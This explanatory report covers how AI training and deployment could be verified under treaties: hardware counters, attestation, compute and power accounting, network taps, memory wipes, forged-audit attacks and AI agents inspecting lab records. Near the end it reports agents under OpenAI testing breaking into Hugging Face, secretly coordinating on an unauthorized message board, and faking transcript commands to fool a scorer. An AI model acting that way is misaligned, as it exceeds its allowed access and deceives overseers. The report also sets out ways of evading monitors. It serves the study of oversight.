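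Ansari compares this with two other ways of counting operations on a chip. The cheapest adapts the counters already in the H100 but offers the weakest protection against a determined cheater. The other spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with its own usage allowance. Ten thousand of them, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would use about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. They would be hard to disable all at once, but no single enclosure protects them. A FlexHEG is easier to enclose, but everything then depends on one processor, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

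A guarantee processor helps rival states only if both of them trust it. Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways to achieve that:

- The states could examine an existing design. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security chips, which experts from any country can inspect.
- They could develop a new design together and require a reason for every choice, which makes it harder to hide a weakness.
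- Each side could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. The AI chip's traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one would then be of no use without a matching one in the other. The two sides would still need an enclosure that both trust, perhaps one side's enclosure inside the other's.

The states would also have to check that factories build the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing every guarantee processor and taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for much closer examination. If a cheater gets 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 10,000 altered devices, it is over 99.99%. Sampling suits limits on large training runs, because breaking them requires many altered devices. It offers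 little protection for a developer's secrets, because a single altered device may be enough to steal a model. The chance that the sample includes that device is only 0.1%.

Estimates of development time vary with how much of the hardware has to be new. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. For mechanisms built into the chip, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips have them. If work began in 2026, enough chips would have them in late 2031 at the earliest. Ansari's April 2026 review classes on-chip counting as plausible but without a working prototype.

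### Checking which model is running

TEEs are much closer to practical use for finished models. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which version of a model is running is commercially useful and feasible with current methods. A company that serves a model from a TEE can have the program include the hash of the model's weights in the attestation report. If the hash matches that of a model an auditor evaluated, customers know they are getting that model. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, already serves all its models from TEEs. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would tie each output to a specific set of weights.

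Attested evaluation uses the same tools to test a model while keeping the developer's weights secret from the auditor and the auditor's test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to answer them. Both agree on a program that runs the tests and outputs only the score and the hash of the weights. They check the attestation report, then each encrypts its material so that only this program can read it. The signed result ties the score to one particular model. An AI system could read a developer's records under the same arrangement.

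If a training log ends with the same weight hash, the verifier can connect the compute, the data and the test score to one model. The verifier could then check a combined rule like Shavit's on reinforcement learning for code generation.

Forged attestations are easier to prevent in an evaluation than in training, because an evaluation may need only one server or rack for a short time, and the two sides can keep it in a room that they guard together. Physical security matters because a developer that could extract keys from the machine could steal the test questions or invent a score, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by states.

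## What can a valid proof or log leave out?

Even a flawless proof or log of a declared run doesn't show whether the developer ran anything else. A proof that covers the right run can still fail to serve the rule's purpose, because lawmakers worry about dangerous models and a proof can only establish facts about numbers and programs.

### Adding up the chip-hours

On chips that the verifier knows about, it can look for hidden work by compute accounting, which means checking that the declared work adds up to roughly what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues do this in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour):

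chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The verifier confirms the declared operations with a proof, a log or recomputation, and separately counts the active chip-hours, for instance with electricity meters on the servers.

The 10,000 chips in the earlier example run for 100 days, each at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second. They provide 24 million chip-hours of 1.44 × 10^18 operations each. If the developer declares a run of 3.46 × 10^25 operations, the formula gives 24 million chip-hours, so the declared run seems to account for all of the chips' time.

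But if the developer's engineers actually reached 50%, the declared run took only 19.2 million chip-hours. The developer could have used the other 4.8 million for a secret run of about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, more than three times what Google used to train PaLM, without changing the verifier's calculation.

Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume high utilisation. But if the verifier assumes 50% and an honest developer manages only 40%, the developer has 4.8 million chip-hours it can't explain. They suggest basing the figure on the best results known for similar work, and perhaps helping the developer reach it. Between rival states, such help would mean giving away technology, although utilisation of about 50% is already common in training.

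A single large training run is easier to verify than the workload of a real data centre, which also runs experiments and serves customers. Utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

Small errors in compute accounting matter more as data centres grow, because the accounting limits the share of computing that a developer can hide, while a cap on training is a fixed number of operations. If 100,000 chips run for 100 days at 42% utilisation and the verifier assumes 40%, the developer could hide 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

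### Measuring power

The verifier could instead estimate the operations from the electricity the chips use. It would multiply the energy by the operations a chip does per unit of energy. That rate varies with the number format, clock speed, temperature and amount of data moving to and from memory. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training throughput for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

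Chips also often repeat calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. The meter counts these repeats, but the declared total leaves them out. If the verifier allows a fifth more operations for repeats, a developer who finds a way to avoid them can use that fifth for hidden work. Banning repeats would remove the need for the allowance but make training substantially less efficient.

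The same power readings can also fit different jobs. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the readings from one server fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and those from a second server fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It actually runs 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, which completes the declared work and an equal amount in secret. The verifier can counter this by rejecting declarations that assign jobs to servers so inefficiently.

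A verifier could also check whether power use rises and falls as expected for the declared job. A cheater might be able to run the declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same power pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how feasible this is. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds monitoring equipment and another tries to defeat it. The project aims to estimate how much computing an H100 does from its power use, with an error of at most 10%. Even if it meets that target, a 10% error on the 10,000-chip run above would be about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, more than it took to train PaLM. Power readings could therefore reveal activity in a data centre that is supposed to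 be idle far more easily than a modest second run in a busy one.

### Watching the traffic

A hidden run needs incoming data, and its results are of little use until they leave the chips. MIRI's system overview therefore proposes placing network taps around groups of chips. Repeating the declared work on the data that entered a group must reproduce everything that left it.

For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips. The heavy traffic between chips stays inside the group, so the taps mainly record prompts, answers and files. A large training run needs a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the internal links, where traffic is so heavy that the taps would probably have to record only a sample of it.

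A secret run could share a cluster that large with the declared one and send almost nothing across the boundary until it finished. The developer would then have to get the weights out, and the 810 gigabytes of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would be conspicuous in the traffic. The developer might instead try to smuggle them out by radio, sound or the power lines. MIRI thinks shielding and jamming could keep such channels below kilobits per second, and at one kilobit per second the transfer would take about 205 years. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

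Basic network taps already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 of them to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. A tap for rival states also has to withstand attacks from both sides, and it needs a companion device that removes messages hidden in the timing and headers of the traffic. The most advanced such companion device cited in MIRI's overview is a reprogrammed network switch. Nobody has built the simpler hard-wired version that a treaty would probably require.

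Taps also don't cover machines outside the boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, a tap design from an Oxford research group, excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

### Leaving no room in memory

A training run has to keep its weights in memory. If the verifier makes the prover fill a machine's memory with numbers the verifier chooses, there is no room for a secret model. To check, the verifier asks for the numbers at random locations, with a tight deadline. A prover that kept something else in part of the memory can't return the numbers for that part in time.

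*Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a method that could show that a GPU is doing nothing except the verifier's test. The prover fills the memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate. The verifier then requests a quick calculation that uses all of them, and repeats the request so often that the GPU has no time for other work. A cheater could move some of the numbers to disk or pass some of the calculation to the CPU. The disk is probably too slow for this, but the author is unsure about the CPU. The author also thinks the note may well contain major errors, and had not tried the method on an H100. The version for a machine that is doing permitted work relies on cryptography that is far too slow to use.

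Wiping memory at intervals is more practical, and engineers have begun testing it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains that sending enough random data to fill a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over an ordinary fast link, so the company has the rack generate the data itself from a short seed. Each number is a hash that depends on earlier hashes, so a cheater who deletes one has to redo a long calculation to recover it.

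In the tests, Amodo Design assumed that the prover has one millisecond to answer. The server's CPU could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the company arranged the numbers to make recovering a missing number take at least 65,536 hashes.

Amodo Design first tried a basic version on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. It wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The company then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200 GPUs. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) as a single block would have taken about 61 hours, because the machine must calculate roughly 2,000 hashes for every one it keeps. Dividing the memory into small blocks avoids much of this extra hashing. The company estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in a rack, would take 43 minutes, but it has not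 wiped one.

Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of the machine's time, but a daily wipe could not include the disks. Amodo Design plans to test writing to several disks at once and is considering data centres that keep storage apart from the chips.

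The verifier also has to wipe every connected machine at the same time, or the prover could move its secret from one to another. MIRI puts the time to fetch data from another server at one to two microseconds, so the one-millisecond deadline would not prevent such a move. According to MIRI's overview, nobody has yet shown that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

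Some memory on each server has to stay unwiped for the operating system and drivers. Amodo Design expects to get this below one gibibyte, which is small for one server. But 2,500 servers with one gibibyte each would have about 2.7 terabytes in total, enough for a 16-bit copy of a model with over a trillion weights. This is an upper limit, because the operating system and drivers would take up some of that space.

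A wipe shows that nothing survived it, but not what the machine did beforehand. It is useful when combined with taps, because a hidden run that lasts longer than the interval between wipes has to send its weights past a tap or lose them.

### Collecting evidence now and judging it later

MIRI's overview combines these methods in one system. The overview is a working draft, and MIRI asks specialists to point out its mistakes. The system's main design choice is to separate capturing evidence from evaluating it.

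The taps run all the time, hashing the traffic without interpreting it and sending only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the data and a list of what each stretch of traffic contained until the verifier picks random samples to check in a sealed environment inside the prover's data centre.

That environment contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the declared work and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the environment only if all three clusters agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves. With zero-knowledge proofs, the second option, no machine controlled by the verifier would handle the prover's data.

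The separation improves security. A tap that only hashes can be a fixed circuit with almost no software to attack. Deciding whether a job broke a rule takes complicated software that changes with the rules, so MIRI confines that software to a space that may be as small as three server racks, which is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

It also lets the verifier re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater has to evade detection by the programs inspectors will use years later as well as the current ones.

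If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A mismatch in the repeated calculation, however, could come from a hardware fault or from cheating, and MIRI warns that a verifier that treats every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, which the draft doesn't specify.

A reader of the LessWrong version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objects that the system covers only the machines enrolled in it, and that developers will move their serious work elsewhere if monitoring makes those machines awkward to use. A reply points out that much inference software already gives repeatable results, so the burden may be smaller than the reader expects. A smaller burden would give developers less reason to leave, but it wouldn't help the verifier find a data centre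 that was never enrolled.

### Sites that nobody declared

To find hidden sites, the verifier has to trace chips and talk to people. A registry can record who owns each AI chip and where it is, and inspectors can check that the chips are there. As with falsified training segments, 300 random checks would probably expose a state that had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips. But a registry can't track chips that were never entered in it, such as smuggled chips or chips made in a secret factory.

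Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send various employees to a building that the verifier secures, so that the developer can't tell who reported something. Even an employee who believes the project is legal may know a fact that contradicts the declaration. Suppliers' staff could also report an undeclared data centre.

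Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively ready to use, since they need no new technology. Tips from whistleblowers contributed to about $2 billion in fines by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023. It is unclear how well these methods would work against a state, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened they are.

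Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's consent, using informants, intercepted communications and hacking, supplemented by satellite images. But other countries may find it hard to check an agency's claims, and the agency may not want to reveal its sources.

A developer could also split a banned project between spare capacity at a known site and a small hidden site, keeping each part too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind of cheating at half the overall limit.

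### Passing the test without having the property

Even if there is no hidden run, a valid certificate can be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can pass cryptographic audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy with a model that lacks the audited property. The developer forges the training data, trains the model honestly on it, and proves true statements about the result, all without breaking the cryptography.

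The main example is an insurance company that wants to deny claims but has to prove that its model is accurate. The company knows the auditor's test cases in advance. It puts them in the training data with the correct answers, then surrounds each one with slightly altered copies labelled "deny", two for every feature of the claim. A decision tree (a model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions) trained on this data learns to answer the test cases correctly and deny nearly everything else. Adding a proof of training doesn't prevent this, because the company did train the model on that data.

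Luck and colleagues tried variants of this on public datasets about subjects such as employment, credit and crime. In one attack designed to make the model wrong as often as possible, the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same source. In the fairness attack, the measured difference between how the model treated men and women was almost zero on the audit data and close to the maximum on new cases.

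Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably reveal the forgery. The developer can add more copies of the audit cases until the two sets have similar averages. Luck and colleagues prove that this always works against one standard statistical test.

The privacy attack is the most relevant to proofs of training, because it needs no advance knowledge of an audit. Differential privacy adds noise during training to hide the influence of any one person's record. Developers set the amount of noise on the assumption that each record appears once. If a developer puts 50 copies of someone's record in the training data, that person has far more influence than the noise can hide, but the proof that the developer followed the training procedure remains valid.

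Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Whether three of the six are vulnerable depends on how an auditor uses them, because the papers describing them suggest using public test data but don't specify when the developer must commit to its model.

The remedy for accuracy and fairness claims is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases, and then to prove how the model performs on them. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of 5%, and the auditor passes any model that gets at most 7% of 10,000 fresh cases wrong. The chance of failing a model that meets the rule is then below 0.1%, as is the chance of passing a model with a true error rate above 9%. The auditor needs new cases for each audit, because a developer that has seen the old ones can train on them.

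This doesn't fix the privacy certificate, because there the developer still chooses the data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that copies would fail the check, but they leave an efficient version to future work. Most of their experiments use decision trees, and their results on neural networks are preliminary. They have not shown that a frontier developer could do the same with a large language model.

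### Counting operations and filtering data

A proof that a training run stayed under a compute cap can also be true without showing that the cap limited the model's abilities, and this gap widens as developers get more from each operation. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run of 10^25 operations would produce a model that used to take 8 × 10^25, and the proof that the run stayed under the cap would still be valid.

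The count can also miss work done elsewhere. For example, a model that learns from text written by a stronger model benefits from the stronger model's training, but the count for the weaker model doesn't include that training.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or capability can hold indefinitely, since chips are also becoming faster and more numerous. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others catch up. A cap could still do that if governments revise it often enough.

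In its overview, MIRI expects compute totals to be insufficient against covert development. The number of training operations and the split between training and inference would not show whether a developer serves only approved models or keeps those models' reasoning readable. MIRI therefore wants evidence that can identify each pass through a model, which is much more intrusive than a count.

Rules about training data have a similar weakness. Suppose a rule bans code for breaking into computers, and the developer has to prove that an agreed filter finds none in its dataset. The developer could use a language model to rewrite each program as a description in ordinary prose, then run the filter and rewrite anything it still catches. The dataset would pass and the proof would be correct, but a model trained on that dataset may still learn the banned techniques.

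The developer can do this because it knows the filter before it commits to the data, just as the insurance company knows the test cases. The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose for audits should help too. If the verifier reveals the filter only after the developer has committed to its dataset, the developer can't adjust the data to fit. But the developer could still disguise the material well enough to fool most filters, and the verifier would need a new filter for the next dataset.

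### Can a better rule close the gap?

Supporters of cryptographic verification can reply that these are faults in the rules, which can be changed. Luck and colleagues make this point about their own attacks. Earlier schemes correctly proved a statement that was too narrow, but a proof can cover almost any property that a program can test.

A compute cap could count the compute used to generate the training data and to train any model the run started from. A rule could also require the developer to prove that the model scores low on dangerous tasks that the verifier chooses after the model is fixed. Baker and colleagues note that much of the verification work is the same whatever the rule. Once the verifier can establish which model, data and code the developer used, it can run new tests on them without new monitoring equipment.

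This reply is convincing for known loopholes but less so for new ones, because lawmakers or treaty partners have to notice each loophole, agree on new wording and turn it into a program while developers keep changing their methods. Some purposes are also hard to write as a program. For example, it takes judgement to decide whether a set of prose descriptions amounts to a course in breaking into computers. MIRI's sealed environment can therefore also run AI inspectors that read the material.

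## What can AI agents find out by reading a developer's records?

AI agents can read a developer's records to find out why a job ran as well as what it computed. These records include code, job submissions, logged results and discussions between engineers, and they often show a purpose that a proof or a signed log leaves out. Agents can also read far more than human inspectors could. But they make mistakes, and they can easily miss work that the developer recorded falsely or not at all.

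### What there is to read

A large developer already keeps most of the records that an inspector would want, because its own staff need them.

| Record | What it contains | What an inspector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Every version of the developer's programs, with the author and date of each change | What a job's program does |
| Job scheduler | The owner, start, end, chips and code version of each job | How the developer divided its chip time |
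| Experiment logs | Settings, datasets, error rates and test scores | Which training method and data a job used, and whether the model improved |
| Compute telemetry | Readings of each chip's activity, memory and power | Whether chips were busy when the scheduler lists them as idle |
| Messages and documents | Plans, results and disagreements | Why the team ran the job |

According to the AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), most AI companies also record their employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation.

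None of these records is enough alone. The scheduler might list a job under a name like "eval-7" that means nothing to an outsider, and the code might support several kinds of training without showing which one the engineers chose. So the inspector has to trace each job across the records.

### Following one job

Take a developer with 10,000 chips and a treaty that allows reinforcement learning on code generation only in declared runs. Over 30 days, the chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the scheduler lists 10,000 jobs. An inspection could go like this:

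1. **Choose the largest jobs.** An agent ranks the jobs by chip-hours. It groups jobs that continue from one another's checkpoints, because a developer could split a large run into many small jobs. It also checks that the jobs and the recorded idle time add up to 7.2 million chip-hours.
2. **Find the code.** One job near the top used 1,024 chips for 12 days, or about 295,000 chip-hours. The agent opens the version of the code listed in the scheduler and finds that it updates the model's weights.
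3. **Find the data.** The experiment log names a dataset of programming problems. Each problem comes with automatic tests that score the model's attempts, which suggests reinforcement learning.
4. **Compare with the declaration.** The developer declared this job as an evaluation of a finished model. An evaluation doesn't change the weights, but this job saved 40 new checkpoints.
5. **Look for an explanation.** The agent searches the messages for the job's name and owner. It might find a plan for an undeclared coding run, or a complaint that somebody had reused an old label by mistake.
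6. **Pass the discrepancy to a human.** The agent links to each record, so the inspector can check the reasoning without repeating the search. The inspector then questions the engineer and decides whether the developer broke the rule.

At the speeds in the earlier examples, this job would have done about 4.2 × 10^23 operations in 4% of the month's chip time. That is more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

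An ordinary script could rank the jobs and add up the hours. Agents are useful for the other steps, where they have to understand unfamiliar code and recognise that a dataset, a job number and a conversation all refer to the same run.

### Questions that need a reader

Some rules depend on what a training job was for. Two reinforcement-learning jobs can run the same code on the same number of chips, one to teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and the other to make it a better programmer. A signed log could record both accurately without showing their purposes. If a rule bans research that increases capabilities, the inspector has to look at the training tasks, the tests the team ran afterwards and the plan it wrote beforehand. Even then the purpose may be unclear, because a team can want a model to be both safer and more capable.

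Good access doesn't always give a precise answer. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks on internal data about models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models in the analysis.

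Some of the records were authentic but misleading. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An AI agent that accepted these estimates would have badly overestimated the model's effect.

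METR also used its access to check a published claim by Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This disagreement is about how to interpret the evidence, so proving that the data are genuine would not resolve it.

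### Whole-lab inspection

The AI Frontiers commentary proposes "whole-lab inspection", a system based on this kind of access, for an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country would send inspectors to the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees and read internal messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry, but could not change anything.

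The inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trust, to search the records for possible violations. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, the inspectors would audit the jobs using the most compute and check whether any were capabilities research. They could also limit how long agents work unattended and monitor how much compute the company uses to run models internally. Another rule might allow further training to make a finished model safer, but forbid it if the model's capabilities rise too much.

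The commentary argues that none of this needs new technology. Companies already have the monitoring systems, and American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand. States could therefore start with human inspectors and use the time gained to develop better technical methods.

This claim is convincing about access, since giving an inspector a read-only account requires no new technology. Interpreting the records is harder. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. One of their examples is the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where 30 American inspectors lived for 13 years and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned missile. Inspectors of an AI company would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is much less clear-cut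 than whether a truck contains a missile.

People who can make that judgement are also expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI agents could reduce the number of experts needed, but someone must still be able to tell when an agent is wrong.

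Trade secrets are another obstacle. The commentary argues that inspection would reveal little more, because rival states can already steal most of these secrets through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. But an inspector could read everything openly, while a thief may get only part of what it wants and risks getting caught. A government that believes it can improve its companies' security therefore still has a reason to refuse inspection. An AI inspector that reported only its verdict might reveal less, if both sides could trust it to keep the rest secret.

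The commentary proposes that chipmakers hand over their production and sales records so that inspectors can look for hidden projects by comparing those records with the compute at declared sites. This relies on the chip supply chain staying concentrated and on each state having access to the suppliers' real figures.

### How accurate are AI readers?

An investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 gives some evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to reconstruct what happened.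 Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

They had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would total about a billion words, which would take a person more than 30 years to read full-time.

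The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed other agents, searched for patterns and selected excerpts for the humans to inspect. They used about $400,000 of computing, for which OpenAI provided free credits, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Wijk and colleagues found this analysis unreliable. The agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often wrote reports that didn't highlight the most important findings. They also tended to accept uncritically the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was. The agents' program for sorting messages was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined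 the two categories.

The agents' work was hard to check because a short excerpt often made little sense without much of the surrounding record. The investigators could only spot-check the work and had to accept many of the agents' conclusions. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

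Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they also say a similar six-day investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI. Better instructions improved the results somewhat during the investigation, and newer models may read records more reliably.

The case was in some ways harder than an inspection, because the investigators had to reconstruct a complicated story from records full of invented names and private abbreviations. Whether a particular job updated a model's weights is a narrower question, and an inspector may be able to answer it from the code. Deciding whether a project counts as capabilities research is closer to what the investigators had to do.

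The investigation can't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because nobody had a full list of the right answers. An inspectorate could measure both by planting discrepancies in a copy of a developer's records and seeing which ones the agents report. If the agents find 90 out of 100, the true detection rate for discrepancies of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of honest jobs cause a false alarm, the agents would have to check about 300 honest jobs without raising one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Real cheating may be harder to find than planted errors, since the cheater has time to prepare a cover story.

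### One real flag in twelve

Even an accurate agent will raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 10 of a developer's 10,000 jobs break a rule, an agent that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant jobs will flag about 9 violations and 100 compliant jobs. Only about one in twelve of its flags will be correct.

If a human needs half a day to investigate each flag, the list takes about 55 working days. An inspectorate with a dozen staff could manage that, and it is far less work than reading 10,000 jobs. But inspectors who have just dismissed eleven flags may not look closely at the twelfth.

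A second agent could check the flags first. If it were as accurate as the first agent and its mistakes were unrelated, about 8 real flags and 1 false one would remain. But two copies of the same model are likely to misunderstand the same records. If the second agent repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 50 false alarms would remain, and only one flag in seven would be real.

Checking the largest jobs first helps more when the rule concerns large runs. If only 200 jobs are big enough for the rule to apply and all 10 violations are among them, the agent flags 9 real violations and about 2 honest jobs. This approach depends on finding large runs that the developer has split into small jobs. It doesn't help with rules that a developer can break with little compute, such as a ban on any training with certain biological data.

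A disguise that fools an agent once will probably fool it every time. A developer that breaks the rule three times is therefore likely to escape detection entirely more often than once in a thousand attempts (0.1^3), which would be the rate if the agent missed 10% of violations at random.

The consequences of a false alarm also depend on who is verifying. A domestic auditor can follow one up with a phone call, but a rival state may take the same question as an accusation. If it has to answer many unfounded questions, it may start refusing.

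### Genuine and false records

All these figures apply only if the records exist and are authentic. A developer could mislead even an agent that reads perfectly by discussing a forbidden project only in person, running it outside the scheduler, deleting the logs or writing false ones.

Some of the records in the OpenAI investigation were false. The agents under investigation believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained faked commands. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every faked command the investigators found was a small, easily spotted test, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. A developer controls its whole logging system, so it could falsify records more easily than these agents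 could.

The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI for the data, because they couldn't search its systems directly. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts. It later supplied 1,196 that matched a simple text search for use of the message board, including some from the first set.

To check whether they had nearly everything, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. An inspector could check a developer's job list the same way, by picking checkpoints at random and looking for the jobs that produced them.

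Supporters of inspection argue that a developer would find it hard to falsify many records consistently. To hide the 12-day job in the earlier example, it would have to alter the scheduler records, telemetry, storage logs, code history and messages, and its employees would have to give matching accounts. Baker and colleagues apply this reasoning to verification as a whole. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence, three of which rely on people rather than equipment.

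If five independent records each have a 50% chance of exposing a forgery, the chance that at least one will is about 97% (1 − 0.5^5). But if one administrator can rewrite all five, they may provide little more protection than a single record. Independence depends mainly on who keeps the record. An electricity supplier's meter readings or a former employee's account are harder for a company to alter than another log on its own servers. A state has more control over such records, because it may own the electricity supplier and can threaten the employee.

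AI could also make it easier to forge consistent records. A cheating developer can use an agent to search thousands of messages for contradictions and fix them before the inspector arrives. Continuous access would leave less time for this than an annual visit, and signed logs or daily published hashes would make it harder to alter records afterwards.

None of these measures stops a developer that plans to cheat from the start. It could give a forbidden project a harmless name, label its datasets to match and tell only a few people the truth. The records would be consistent and unaltered, but their descriptions would be false. The agent could still discover the deception from what the code does and what the data contain, so it should examine them instead of relying on their labels. Interviews could also help, though few employees would know enough to contradict the story.

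### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators were to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

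On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Without the architecture, METR probably could not make its own architecture-based estimate of training compute.

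Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

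In METR's study of research speed, which began before the September pledge and is separate from it, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to speed up. The public therefore has to rely on the judgement of METR, which saw the evidence.

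OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
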